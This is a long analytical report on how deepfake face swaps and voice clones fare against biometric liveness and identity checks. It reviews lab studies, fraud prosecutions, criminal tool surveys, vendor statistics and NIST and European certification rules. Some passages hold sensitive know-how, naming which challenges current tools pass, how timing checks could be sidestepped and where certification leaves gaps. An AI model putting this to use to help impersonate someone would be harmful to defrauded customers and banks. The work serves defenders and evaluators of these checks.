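The most recent test, reported in *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026), used live sessions and software that anyone can download. Six volunteers each recorded six genuine sessions and 12 attacks, for a total of 108 sessions. In the attacks, a program replaced the volunteer's face with someone else's, and a virtual camera fed the result to the service. Half the attacks used DeepFaceLive and half used FaceFusion. They impersonated 24 people, whom the researchers matched to the volunteers by gender and ethnic group because mismatches in those traits most often spoil a swap.

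Each session began with the person holding still for two seconds. The service then requested five, six or nine actions in random order. These included head turns, leans, expressions such as a smile, covering part of the face, and combinations of two actions. Each action had a ten-second limit (Drtil, 2026, *Detection of Facial Deepfakes Using Interactive Liveness Tests*). One part of the software checked that the person had performed the action, for example by measuring the angle of the head or the overlap between hand and face. Another part scored the picture with a public deepfake detector that had not been trained on output from either tool.

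The detector separated attacks from genuine sessions with an AUC of 0.878 while the volunteers held still, and an average AUC of 0.988 across the requested movements. The gain of 0.110 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.032 to 0.161, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

The difference in scores may not come entirely from the movements. The still segment lasted two seconds, while the score with movements averaged at least five actions, and averaging over more footage reduces the noise in any detector's output. No single kind of action came near 0.988. A fair control would have people hold still for just as long, but the study didn't include one. Firc and colleagues present the comparison as a test of the whole procedure, and by that standard it succeeded.

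| Requested action | AUC against DeepFaceLive | AUC against FaceFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Hold still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Head turn or lean | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Cover part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Two demands at once | 0.932 | 0.867 |

FaceFusion's output was harder to detect when the person covered their face than when they held still. Of the eight comparisons with holding still, only this one has a confidence interval that excludes zero, and with that many comparisons one could do so by chance. If the difference is real, a plausible cause is that FaceFusion can recognise a hand in front of the face and leave it out of the swap. The researchers tested it only with that feature on.

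The complete system, which added a second detector and required every action to be completed, accepted two of the 72 attacks, an attack acceptance rate (APCER) of 2.8%. It rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions, or 11.1%. If the sessions were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 0.3% to 10% for attacks and from 3% to 26% for genuine users. The real uncertainty is larger because the sessions came from only six people, all of the same broad ethnic group. The researchers had also set the thresholds beforehand using recordings of one person.

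The researchers excluded sessions that ran out of time and did not record how many there were. In use, the system would reject these sessions, so including them could only lower the attack acceptance rate and raise the share of genuine users rejected. The true rejection rate for genuine users may be higher than one session in nine, which is already high for a bank and a bigger problem for a group whose members must pass the check repeatedly.

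### The hand in front of the face in 2022

Covering the face with a hand was the best challenge in an earlier and larger study. For *GOTCHA*, Mittal, Hegde and Memon (2022) filmed 47 people doing eight tasks, including turning the head, putting on sunglasses, sticking out the tongue and shining a flash on the face. They then used three programs to impersonate each person with footage of the others. The collection has 409 genuine videos and 55,838 fakes.

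The programs mostly failed to draw the hand at all. Only 6% to 11% of the fakes passed an automatic check that a hand had covered the face, compared with 73% to 98% for head movement. A missing task added about three times as much to the machine's suspicion score as poor picture quality did.

Forty-three people judged a selection of the videos, in which impostor and target looked broadly alike. Their AUC was 0.886 and their accuracy 81%. An automatic score reached an AUC of 0.801, while two published deepfake detectors were close to guessing, at 0.50 and 0.54. The automatic score would probably do worse in real use, because it compared each fake with a genuine video of the target doing the same task, which a service would seldom have, and because the results included people from the training data. The tasks also made genuine videos look more suspicious to the judges, though by about half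 as much as for the most convincing fakes, and the flash was particularly confusing.

Mittal and colleagues then improved one of the programs by training it for about three weeks on more varied footage of the target and adding a component that separates the face from objects in front of it. The improved version handled several of the challenges, especially those that cover the face. In 2022 this required the kind of footage that exists mainly for celebrities. In tests by Firc and colleagues, FaceFusion handled challenges involving hands with only a few photographs of each target.

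The researchers responded to the improved program by asking for several tasks in a row. After four tasks, the suspicion scores for its output were close to 90%, far above the 37% threshold that had worked best for human judges. Because a caller must pass every task, each added task may expose a weakness in another part of an attacker's software, but it also creates another chance of rejecting a genuine user. If each task wrongly rejected 3% of genuine users, independently of the others, a sequence of four would reject about 11%.

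### Whispering, singing and clapping on the telephone

Yasur and colleagues tested nine audio tasks, including singing, humming, coughing and clapping while talking, with 20 volunteers. Their full system classified 91% to 100% of responses correctly, depending on the task. The best ordinary detector reached 71% on normal speech from the same voice converter.

Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024), in *PITCH*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale with a newer converter, FreeVC. One hundred people recorded 18,600 clips of normal speech and 20 tasks, and the researchers generated 1.6 million fakes by converting each person's recordings into the voices of the others. They gave every clip a degradation score:

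degradation = ⅓ × [(1 − task done) + share of word information lost + (1 − naturalness ÷ 5)]

"Task done" is 1 if the speaker did the task and 0 if not, and a separate model rates naturalness out of 5. A clip without the requested whisper, with 40% of the word information lost and a naturalness of 4, scores (1 + 0.4 + 0.2) ÷ 3, or 0.53. The researchers treated anything above 0.25 as fake.

With normal speech, this score had an AUC of only 0.56. It rose to 0.98 when callers spoke over instrumental music, 0.97 when they cupped a hand over the mouth or used foreign words, and 0.92 when they whispered. It was 0.51 for clapping, 0.54 for coughing and 0.57 for imitating an accent. The headline AUC of 0.887 is the average for the ten best tasks. The researchers picked those ten using the same data, so the average would probably be somewhat lower on new data. The average over everything they tested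 was 0.744.

Six of the nine tasks from the 2023 study, including accents, changes of pace, clapping and coughing, no longer worked well against FreeVC. The two teams scored the responses differently, which may account for part of the change, but the newer converter was also clearly better at these tasks. Yasur and colleagues had themselves pointed out another weakness of clapping, which is that an attacker can mix in the sound from a second microphone without passing it through the converter.

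Human listeners were less useful on the telephone than they had been with video. On a selection of the best fakes, their accuracy was 52% for normal speech, where guessing would give 50%, and 72.6% for the ten selected tasks. Accuracy on the tasks rose to 79.4% when listeners saw the machine's answer, and to 84.5% when the machine's answer replaced theirs whenever it was more confident. The machine alone scored 87.7%. When a listener was right at first and the machine was wrong, the listener switched to the wrong answer 30% of the time. An adviser at a bank could therefore use such a tool, but shouldn't expect to catch most of its mistakes.

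Reviewers judged that people had done the requested task in about 86% of genuine recordings, but in only 43% when the task was to speak while holding their nose. A service that required callers to complete the task would therefore reject about one in seven genuine attempts before checking whether the voice was real.

An attacker can also target the checking software. In *D-CAPTCHA++*, Nguyen-Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the 2023 system and altered cloned speech in ways that people can't hear. About a third of these attempts fooled the deepfake detector. After the researchers retrained the detector on altered speech, the share fell to about 2%, though this result covers only the kind of attack the retraining had prepared it for.

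### Response time as evidence

Software takes time to redraw a face, so a service can also measure how quickly the response arrives. In Firc and colleagues' sessions, the median time to satisfy the checking software was 3.1 seconds for genuine users, 3.6 for FaceFusion and 4.0 for DeepFaceLive. All six volunteers were slower in attacks than in their own genuine sessions, by a median of one second.

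Timing alone gave an AUC of 0.732 per session, which is too weak for a decision but useful alongside the picture. It helped most with actions that covered the face, where the picture helped least. Timing had an AUC of 0.800 for those actions, so FaceFusion handled hands successfully, but doing so slowed it down.

One second is long for a rendering delay. Part of it may have come from the checking software failing to recognise a badly drawn gesture, so that the volunteer had to keep holding it. If so, a generator that drew gestures better would shorten the delay without being any faster. The size of the gap is also uncertain because the excluded sessions were the slowest ones. If most of them were attacks, the real gap was larger than one second, and if most were genuine, it was smaller.

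Delay is now almost useless for detecting a converted voice. The one-second limit that Yasur and colleagues proposed would not stop any recent live converter. *MeanVC* (2025) reports a total delay of 212 milliseconds, including 160 spent collecting the sound to convert. Guo and colleagues' converter has a delay of 77 milliseconds. *Zero-VC* converts speech in 20-millisecond pieces without waiting for any later sound, and computing adds about one millisecond per piece. Ordinary variation in telephone connections and human reactions is much larger than that.

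Live video is slower. The face swap by Luo and colleagues generates frames in groups, so it must wait for a whole group's footage before it can finish that group's first frame, however many frames a second it produces. *Runway Characters* (2026) describes an animated speaker that an AI agent controls, with no human operator to copy. The median delay from the agent's speech to the viewer was 0.56 seconds, not counting the time the agent would need to understand a request.

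Kably (2026), in *A Dual-Stream Challenge-Response Protocol for Ocular Liveness Verification*, proposes a much finer test of timing. The user watches a dot that moves unpredictably and changes in brightness while an infrared camera records the eye. According to the physiological studies that Kably cites, the gaze follows such a target after about 150 milliseconds, and the pupil begins to react to light after 230 to 357. The proposed score rewards an eye that follows the dot and penalises one that does so at the wrong time:

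score = gaze match + pupil match − 2 × penalty

penalty = (gaze delay − 150)² ÷ (2 × 20²) + (pupil delay − 290)² ÷ (2 × 30²)

Each match is a correlation and can't exceed 1. The 20 and 30 are the assumed spreads, in milliseconds, of genuine users' delays. A genuine user's penalty averages 1. If rendering adds 25 milliseconds to each delay, the average rises to 2.1. If it adds 50, the average rises to 5.5, which outweighs even a perfect match.

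Kably tested this only in simulation, with 10,000 trials for each kind of attack and no human subjects. In the simulation, a fake is a genuine response plus a rendering delay, and the results follow directly from that assumption.

| Rendering delay | AUC with one round | AUC with ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0.502 | 0.492 |
| 10 ms | 0.541 | 0.643 |
| 25 ms | 0.717 | 0.966 |
| 50 ms | 0.947 | 1.000 |
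| 75 ms | 0.997 | 1.000 |

The test therefore fails once synthesis is fast enough to remove the delay, and repeating the test cannot help, a limit Kably acknowledges. Repetition may also help less at 25 milliseconds than the table indicates. The simulation draws a new reaction time for every round, but some people are consistently slower than others, and an ordinary webcam or a slow screen adds its own delay every time. Averaging doesn't remove a constant difference, so a genuine user with slow equipment would look like a deepfake.

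An attacker could also get around the test without faster rendering. Kably notes that the attacker could relay the moving dot to a real person and send back that person's eye movements, which would pass the timing check. The simulation assumes that a fake must copy a human operator's eye movements. Software that generated the movements itself would not have to wait for an operator's reflexes, so it would have about 150 milliseconds to draw the gaze, and it could pause if it finished early. Current AI-controlled characters seem too slow for this, but better engineering could close the gap.

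### The cost of a new challenge

Defenders' best argument is that they choose the task. Changing an instruction takes minutes, while the attacker has to collect examples, retrain a model and keep it fast enough for a live call. *DF-Captcha* concludes that this puts the defender a step ahead. In *PITCH*, Mittal and colleagues go further, asserting that there will always be some sound a deepfake can't produce faithfully, because the models don't simulate the physics of speech or the human vocal tract.

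Their own results give little support to "always". They attribute the converter's trouble with high-pitched speech to a lack of high voices in its training data, which more recordings of such voices could fix. A generator only has to produce sound that the checking software can't distinguish from a real person's, which doesn't require simulating a throat. They also tested no commercial cloning service.

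Changing a challenge is easy, but testing whether the new one works takes a lot of effort. *PITCH* used 100 volunteers and 1.6 million fakes to find that half of its 20 tasks were of little use, and that result applied mainly to one converter. Customers must also be able and willing to do the task, and must do it correctly, which rules out many of the tasks that would be hardest to fake. Randomizing details, such as the exact angle of a head turn, prevents an attacker from preparing a clip in advance, but it doesn't stop a generator that has been trained to produce head turns.

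Attackers can often wait for improvements that other developers make for ordinary commercial reasons. Film-makers, for example, want face swaps that still work when a hand passes in front of the face. *DF-Captcha* suggested asking the caller to turn around, since face models of the time couldn't draw the back of a head. *LiveAnimate* (2026) animates a person's whole body from a single picture at almost 20 frames a second, using two data-centre processors. This doesn't prove that it would pass such a challenge, but developers now train for whole-body movement. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes Vidu S1, an animated character that changes its actions in response to spoken instructions. A similar system could in principle answer challenges on many calls at once without a human operator for each.

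Neither side's argument holds against every attacker. Someone who downloads a face-swapping program and has never practised against the service will probably fail a random sequence of movements, as 70 of the 72 attacks did in Firc and colleagues' sessions. A challenge is worth having against such attackers, provided the service can offer rejected customers another way in. But a frontier-level impersonator can train on every challenge a service is known to use, and customers see those challenges whenever they log in. Firc and colleagues recommend retesting challenges as attack tools change, which is sound advice, but a service can test only with the tools it can obtain.

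## What fraud records and studies of criminal tools show

Courts and reporters have documented some of the cases in which criminals used synthetic voices and faces to steal money and open bank accounts. News reports tend to call all of these cases deepfake fraud, but only those that involved an automated voice match, face check or liveness check are evidence about biometric checks. In the others, the synthetic voice or face fooled a person over the phone or on a screen.

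### An automated face check at ABN AMRO

A Dutch prosecution is the clearest case of an automated check failing. The bank ABN AMRO let people open accounts by submitting a photo ID and taking a selfie. According to Dutch News' *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026), prosecutors said a man deceived the bank's face recognition software with altered images of his own face. He took some identity documents from social media and got others from people who answered an advertisement for a flat in Amsterdam and sent copies.

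In June 2026 the Amsterdam court sentenced the man to two and a half years in prison, six months of it suspended. Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto's van slachtoffers* (2026), a summary of a newspaper report, reports 47 accounts, while prosecutors counted 46. He told the court he knew nothing about the deepfakes. He said he had photographed himself for a job making AI-generated TikTok videos, and that someone else had produced the images by controlling his computer remotely.

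The conviction is strong evidence that a large bank's automated face check accepted synthetic images dozens of times. The attack acceptance rate is unknown because the reports don't give the number of failed applications. The rate would be 94% if there were 50 applications in all, but less than 5% if there were 1,000. The reports mention photographs and selfies but no video, so it is unclear whether the bank ran a liveness check. It is also unclear whether he showed the images to a camera or injected them.

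The bank noticed the fraud because one application combined a woman's identity document with a selfie of a man. Omroep Flevoland's *Almeerder (38) langer vast voor oplichting bank* seems to describe the same case, although it doesn't name the bank. It reports that the bank went to the police in May 2025, after an internal investigation, and that police arrested a second suspect on 28 October 2026.

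Such mistakes make prolific fraudsters much more likely to end up in court. If each false account carries a 2% chance of an obvious mistake, someone who opens 46 accounts has about a 60% chance of making at least one. Court records are therefore likely to miss most people who use a fake once or twice.

In a Spanish case, a mistake also exposed the suspect when his face-changing software briefly failed and showed his real face. SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026) reports that police arrested the man, who allegedly made 38 attempts to impersonate 30 people during live video identification. He was trying to obtain digital certificates, which let the holder log in and sign documents with legal effect, so a single successful fake could have given him a credential that worked without further imitation. The report doesn't specify how many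 attempts succeeded or whether software or staff judged the video, so the case is not yet evidence that an automated check failed.

### People deceived at Fideuram and in Hong Kong

The largest of these thefts relied on deceiving people. In February 2026, fraudsters stole €95 million from Fideuram, the private banking arm of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, according to two unnamed sources cited in Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026). The newspaper Corriere della Sera first reported the theft that September, and Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) retells Corriere's account step by step.

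Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive. The sender asked him to make urgent transfers for an international deal, citing technical problems that prevented Intesa from acting directly. Then a man phoned, claiming to be the head of a large law firm's Italian office. Molesini knew the lawyer and thought he recognised the voice, which the fraudsters had apparently cloned. Emails that appeared to come from the law firm supplied the account details, and Molesini asked the finance director to send the money.

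Fideuram soon noticed irregularities and alerted other banks and the authorities. Reuters' sources said that about €53 million had been recovered and some €36 million was still missing. That leaves about €6 million of the €95 million unexplained, so at least one of the three figures is probably imprecise. Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment.

In the 2024 Hong Kong theft, an employee of the engineering firm Arup was suspicious of a message about a confidential transaction. The employee then joined a video conference in which the company's chief financial officer seemed to confirm the request, and Arup lost $25 million. Il Post wrongly describes the victim as a financial institution.

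These thefts show that synthetic media can persuade people to send very large sums when the story is plausible. Neither account mentions a voiceprint comparison or a liveness check, so the thefts are not evidence that such checks fail. In the Fideuram case, it is hard to tell how much the voice contributed, because the message and the emails supported the same story. But the chairman knew the lawyer, so the call is better evidence of a convincing clone than a call impersonating a stranger would be.

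The thefts also don't show that an automated check would have done better. A voice match would have needed a voiceprint of the lawyer, who didn't work for the bank, and good clones often pass voice matching in lab tests. Calling the lawyer back on a known number would probably have been more useful.

None of these cases required a cloned voice to get past an automated voice match. The evidence that such systems accept clones comes from reporters' tests and laboratory experiments. Criminals may still have done this, since such cases are particularly hard to prove. Investigators would have to find the call, obtain a recording and establish that the speaker was not the customer.

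### The tools that criminals discuss

The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) examines software that could defeat checks on new bank customers. Banco Santander and the security company Group-IB led the work for the Cybercrime Atlas, a research collaboration that the Forum hosts. The researchers gathered widely discussed tools from darknet forums, Telegram channels and other social media between July 2024 and April 2025. They assessed 17 face-swapping tools and eight camera-injection tools, and withheld the tools' names to limit misuse.

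The researchers relied on the face-swapping tools' websites and documentation and did not run the tools against live identity checks. They state that the findings do not rest on "direct empirical testing."

| Capability claimed for the tool | Face-swapping tools |
|---|---|
| Swaps faces in real time | 5 of 17 |
| Swaps in real time and can feed the result into a verification session | 3 of 17 |
| Reproduces fine facial expressions | 6 of 17 |
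| Blends the face better in poor light | 2 of 17 |
| Clones voices | 0 of 17 |

Most of the tools were made for legitimate purposes. About 11 were for entertainment or social media, four were for professional work such as visual effects, and two seemed to be for security testing. The counts could be too high or too low, because a seller may exaggerate what its software can do, and the maker of an entertainment program has no reason to mention that it works in a bank's identity check. An attacker can also combine a face swapper with a separate injection tool, so tools other than the three in the table matter too.

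The study also reports that its researchers consistently observed face swaps falling out of sync with a liveness check's prompts. This is hard to reconcile with the study being a review of documentation, since developers seldom advertise such failures. The claim may well be true, because Firc and colleagues measured delays in live attacks with two face-swapping programs, but it shouldn't count as a second measurement.

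The evidence on camera injection is a little more direct. The study refers to "aggregated testing" and reports that the researchers did not fully validate the tools against every commercial product. It doesn't name the products tested or give the number of attempts, so it provides no attack acceptance rate for these tools either.

Three of the eight injection tools were free, and the others cost between about $10 and $3,000. Three handled both live video and recordings, and another three accepted only material prepared in advance. Half required the user to remove the phone's built-in restrictions, a change that an app can often detect. Most responded poorly to random prompts, and only one stayed even partly synchronised.

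These tools sometimes worked against checks in a web browser but generally failed against checks in an app that tested the device and issued challenges. This is consistent with the fact that a web page can get only limited evidence about the camera. The researchers concluded that most of the tools could not reliably defeat modern identity checks.

The executive summary is more alarming. It says some face-swapping tools already produce real-time impersonations "capable of undermining" remote identity checks, while the chapter on forecasts says the tools show limited ability to get past advanced checks. Both could be true if many services use weak checks, and the ABN AMRO case suggests some do. That fraud apparently required only altered photographs. It came to light in spring 2025, just as the study's collection of tools ended.

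The sample also excludes any tool that its owner never discusses in public, and the most capable attackers have good reason to keep their tools private. It is also more than a year and a half old. It is therefore a reasonable guide to what an ordinary fraudster could buy in early 2025, but not to what a frontier-level impersonator could build now.

### What the study forecasts

In January 2026 the World Economic Forum study forecast that cheaper and easier tools would allow more attacks, and more complex ones, over the following 12 to 15 months. Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges would remain the main targets, but gambling and telecommunications companies would be increasingly affected. Face swaps would become more realistic. Presentation attacks would continue, but injection attacks would grow as more services adopted active liveness checks. Differences between countries' rules would hamper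 defenders at first, and regulators would probably align them later.

The forecast about injection is plausible because active checks give attackers a reason to switch from photographs and old recordings to injected face swaps. Face swaps will also very likely become more realistic.

The other forecasts will be hard to check because the study doesn't say how large an increase in attacks would confirm them. It says ready-made kits could bring the expected growth in less than a year, while tighter controls on generative AI could delay it. For the recent growth in injection attacks, the study relies on percentages published by vendors.

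### Vendors' growth figures

The World Economic Forum study cites two companies that sell identity checks. iProov reported a 783% increase in injection attacks in 2024, and Jumio reported an 88% increase in 2025. CyberSec24's *Deepfake ID Checks Surge as Driver's Licenses Are Targeted* (November 2026) cites another vendor, Entrust, which reported that deepfake detections had risen 165% in a year.

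A vendor can count only the attacks it detects. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts each year, and the vendor's software catches 20% of them in the first year and 53% in the second. Detections rise by 165%, from 200 to 530, although the number of attacks hasn't changed and fewer succeed. If fakes instead improve faster than the detector, detections may fall while successful fraud increases.

The percentages also come without a baseline. A 783% increase could mean going from 12 attacks to 106, or from 12,000 to 106,000. A vendor that gains customers will see more attacks even if each customer faces the same number as before. The share of sessions that were attacks would be more informative, if the vendor explained how it confirmed the attacks. If it counts every session its software flags, many of the flagged sessions may come from genuine customers, as with the virtual-camera detector that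 Kurmankhojayev and colleagues tested.

Vendors also profit when people worry about attacks. About a month after Dutch prosecutors presented the ABN AMRO case in court, iProov (2026) published a dramatic retelling of it. The case is real and the retelling may be accurate, but iProov sells liveness checks and has little reason to publicise a fall in attacks. Still, vendors see far more identity checks than any outside researcher. Their detections are decent evidence that criminals are trying these methods, but they can't show how fast the problem is growing or how often the attacks succeed.

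### A bank's clean record

Lloyds and Santander told reporters that they had seen no fraud from cloned voices. A bank records a successful imitation as a genuine call, so the value of such a statement depends on how often someone later traces these imitations.

Let n be the number of successful imitations and r the chance that someone traces any one of them to the check that failed. If the cases are independent,

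P(clean record) = (1 − r)ⁿ

If a bank traces 5% of successful imitations, it has a 36% chance of recording none when there have been 20, and a 0.6% chance when there have been 100. If it traces 1%, the chance of recording none of 100 is 37%. A clean record is therefore good evidence against widespread fraud if banks trace even a small share of cases, but weak evidence against a few dozen successful imitations.

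A falsely opened account is probably less likely to be discovered than a stolen one. When a thief empties a customer's account, the customer complains. The people whose documents the ABN AMRO fraudster used had no reason to look for accounts they had never opened.

The bank itself may also lose little. According to Drimble, criminals used the accounts for bank helpdesk fraud, in which a caller poses as bank staff and persuades people to move their money. Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026) puts the damages awarded to ABN AMRO at just over €13,000, less than €300 per account. The helpdesk victims may have lost much more, but their complaints would have been about the phone call. A bank could handle those complaints without re-examining the selfie used to open the account.

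Banks also don't always publicise the losses they know about. The press first reported the Fideuram theft seven months after it happened. Molesini resigned in March for what he called personal reasons, and the bank gave no further explanation at the time.

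## Certification tests and official rules for biometric checks

Fraud records and reporters' tests don't show how often a particular product accepts a fake, so organisations that buy biometric checks depend largely on official rules and laboratory certificates. The most detailed rules are in NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines*. Their latest revision took almost four years and drew nearly 6,000 public comments. NIST (2025) lists controls against injection attacks and forged media among the main changes in the July 2025 edition.

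### NIST's rules for logging in

SP 800-63B-4 (Temoshok et al.), the volume on logging in, states that voice comparison "SHALL NOT be used." This is a requirement, since the document uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It still allows faces, fingerprints and irises, and the section gives no separate reason for excluding voice.

A permitted biometric counts only when used with a physical authenticator, a device such as a phone or security key that proves it holds a particular secret. The service must also offer a non-biometric alternative. Face checks must include liveness detection. The companion volume, SP 800-63A-4, covers identity proofing, when a service first establishes who someone is. It is stricter on two of the three error rates.

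| Measure | Logging in | Identity proofing |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate | Must be 1 in 10,000 or better | Must be 1 in 10,000 or better |
| False non-match rate | Should be below 5% | Must be 1% or better |
| Attack acceptance rate (IAPAR) | Should be below 7% | Must be below 7% for remote checks |

At login, a service may allow five failures in a row, or ten if it has adequate liveness detection, before it must delay each further try by at least 30 seconds. After 50 failures, or 100 with liveness detection, it must switch off the biometric.

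These limits work much better against strangers than against imitators. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, a stranger with 100 tries has about a 1% chance of getting in. A fake that passes 7% of the time would almost certainly succeed within 100 independent tries. The physical authenticator is therefore the main protection against a distant attacker, because even a perfect copy of the user's face won't let them log in unless they also control the device. The biometric mainly protects against someone who has stolen the device.

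Temoshok and colleagues give several reasons for this arrangement, the most important being that biometric characteristics are not secrets. Anyone can photograph a face, lift a fingerprint from an object or capture an iris with a good camera. Liveness detection reduces the risk, but the service then has to trust the sensor and the software behind it. This argument would hold even if deepfakes had never improved, because attackers can obtain the original characteristics.

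The other reasons include privacy and the fact that a biometric comparison gives a probability, while a cryptographic key is either right or wrong. A service can also cancel and replace a stolen key, but few products offer the existing techniques for cancelling a stolen biometric template.

The guideline recommends comparing biometrics on the user's own device, because a central system lets attackers operate on a larger scale. A service that compares them centrally must authenticate the sensor or device before it captures a biometric sample.

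The rules apply to federal information systems, except national security systems. They cover employees, contractors and members of the public who use government services online. Other organisations, including the banks that still use voice identification, may adopt them voluntarily.

### Injection and forged media at identity proofing

Someone enrolling for the first time has no registered device yet, which may be why the 7% limit is compulsory at that stage. Temoshok and colleagues warn that every kind of remote identity proofing, including video interviews with trained staff, is vulnerable to injected media.

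They require services to look for signs that footage did not come from a genuine sensor, such as a virtual camera, an emulator or a phone with its built-in restrictions removed. Services must also analyse all submitted media for forgery and send it over a protected channel. Device attestation is only recommended. In video interviews, staff must make random requests, such as asking the applicant to move an object between the camera and their face. This example may be a poor choice against some current software, since covering the face did not make FaceFusion's output easier to detect in Firc and colleagues' live sessions.

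The biggest gap in these rules is the lack of a maximum acceptance rate for injected fakes. The 7% limit comes from tests of presentation attacks. For forged media, a service must test its detection software, record how many fakes it misses, and disclose the figure on request to organisations that rely on its checks. A service whose detector missed 40% of injected fakes could apparently comply. The test also only has to include "available" fakes, so it can leave out those made with a generator that an attacker keeps private.

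NIST explains that the guidelines set controls for particular attacks that AI tools can carry out or scale up, but not for AI as a separate threat. This is sensible, since a service has to stop a fake video whether a person or a program made it, but it leaves open how strong an attacker a service should prepare for.

### How the European injection test works

The European standards body CEN approved the first formal specification for testing injection defences in October 2024 and published it that November. The specification, CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099), is provisional, with an initial life of three years. National standards bodies publish their own copies with different dates. DIN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025) is the German version of the 2024 text. SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026) is the Swedish version.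 It is also a first edition with the same scope, so the later date seems to mark its adoption in Sweden, not a revision.

ISO/IEC 25456, an international standard based on this specification, is in preparation. Its first working draft, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), describes the test. The laboratory starts from a document that describes the product, the threats it should withstand and its defences. Testers then try to find a way to feed false footage into the product, for example with a virtual camera or software that intercepts pictures inside the phone. If they succeed, they send fakes such as old recordings and face swaps, starting with the simplest. If they can't find a way in within the time allowed, they don't have to make any fakes.

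| Level | Injection methods | Kinds of fake | Minimum effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | None | Developer's self-assessment, or 2 to 3 days at a laboratory |
| Substantial | 2 | 10 | 25 person-days |
| High | 3 | 15 | 30 person-days |

A Basic result can therefore rest entirely on the developer's own declaration. At the higher levels, a fake that gets through once reveals a weakness, and if the testers can repeat the attack, they rate its difficulty. They assign points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge and equipment it needs, the difficulty of obtaining the product and the victim's biometric data, and any human supervision. They give one score for developing the attack and another for repeating it, then add the two. A total of 10 to 19 is Basic, 20 to 29 Enhanced Basic, 30 to 39 Substantial, and 40 or more High.

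A product fails if a repeatable attack rated at or below its test level succeeds, or if its rate of wrongly rejecting genuine users doesn't match the rate stated in the laboratory's starting document. A product tested at Substantial can still pass if an attack rated High fools it, but the laboratory records that attack as a remaining risk.

The ratings can also fall over time. Suppose several specialists need more than 25 days, some restricted information and custom equipment to develop an attack on a product that is moderately hard to obtain. Developing the attack scores 25 points. Repeating it takes an expert up to three days with the same equipment and access, which adds 16 points, for a total of 41. If AI then lets one competent person develop the attack in under a week, the total drops to 29. A product could have been certified as Substantial despite the attack at 41 points, but would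 fail at 29. David Yambay of the test laboratory iBeta presents this flexibility as an advantage in a sponsored Biometric Update article, *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), but it is an advantage only if someone repeats the test.

The draft also has a category above High, "not practical", for attacks that only powerful organisations such as intelligence agencies could carry out. The rules therefore imply that a product could be defeated by such an attack and still pass at the top level. A frontier-level impersonator is assumed to have roughly comparable skills, so the highest certificate may not cover some of the attacks that matter most to a coalition.

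The European specification also explicitly excludes presentation attacks, attacks deeper inside the system, and cryptographic mechanisms such as secure elements, which are protected chips that store keys. A laboratory can check whether a product rejects altered phones, but it doesn't assess the chip whose keys may sign the attestation.

The test also isn't designed to measure an attack acceptance rate. Carta calls its approach deterministic, meaning that testers look for a weakness they can reproduce, and adds that no system is invulnerable. The draft does require at least 300 sessions with genuine users to measure how often the product wrongly rejects them, and it recommends a maximum of 15%.

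### From a specification to a requirement

ETSI, another European standards body, sets requirements for remote identity proofing in TS 119 461. Biometric Update's *ETSI’s identity proofing standard is becoming more crucial* describes a process in which the service collects evidence, validates it, links it to the applicant and issues a result that auditors can check. That link depends on face matching, with checks for presentation and injection attacks.

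Accounts differ on whether injection testing is already mandatory. In April 2025, Carta expected the next revision of TS 119 461 to require tests under the CEN specification. Yambay said in June 2026 that Europe was still moving towards a mandatory date. A month later, Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reported that the ETSI standard already required testing and documented evidence. The last two accounts could both be right if ETSI requires some injection testing but does not yet require the CEN method.

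The international standard will probably take longer than its sponsors hoped. ISO/IEC's *Ballot text for NP 25456 Biometric data injection attack detection* gives 1 July 2027 as the last date in its project plan, apparently for publication. In June 2026, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* was still a working draft. Earlier that year, Chris Allgrove of the British laboratory Ingenium said a mature standard was almost two years away, according to Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved*.

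iBeta opened its injection testing service in June 2026, with tests up to the High level. Allgrove reported that the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies authentication products, had added injection requirements to its biometric certification, and that Britain was preparing guidance for its own digital identity framework. Biometric Update's *Unissey first to receive injection attack detection certification* dates the first certified product to December 2024. Biometric Update's *CEN/TS 18099 standard* lists later High-level results for Identomat and Innovatrics.

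### The vendors' best results

iProov has the strongest published claims. For presentation attacks, a certificate from the FIDO Alliance (2024) reports that its face check accepted 0.00% of fakes and rejected 0.14% of genuine users. The certificate also gives a false acceptance rate of 0.021%, or about one stranger in 4,800. That is twice the false match rate NIST allows, although the certificate may count whole sessions with several tries where NIST counts single comparisons. iProov's *Certifications* cites this certificate as part of its evidence of meeting the NIST rules, while acknowledging that NIST requires no particular certification.

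The product passed a High test for injection attacks at Ingenium in September 2025, according to Biometric Update's *iProov certified for biometric deepfake protection with Ingenium IAD test*. It then took the laboratory's tougher Level 4 test, the 40-day evaluation in which no injection succeeded and 1.3% of genuine attempts failed. iProov (2026) says the plan included at least three injection methods and 15 kinds of fake, but the testers couldn't get any of the methods to work, so they never delivered a fake.

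This is a good result for the product's defences against tampering, and stopping the fake before it reaches the liveness model is the right aim. But the Level 4 test provides no evidence about whether that model would recognise a deepfake if an attacker got in. iProov says the evidence is published but offers the laboratory's report only on request, and Ingenium doesn't seem to have published its own statement about the test.

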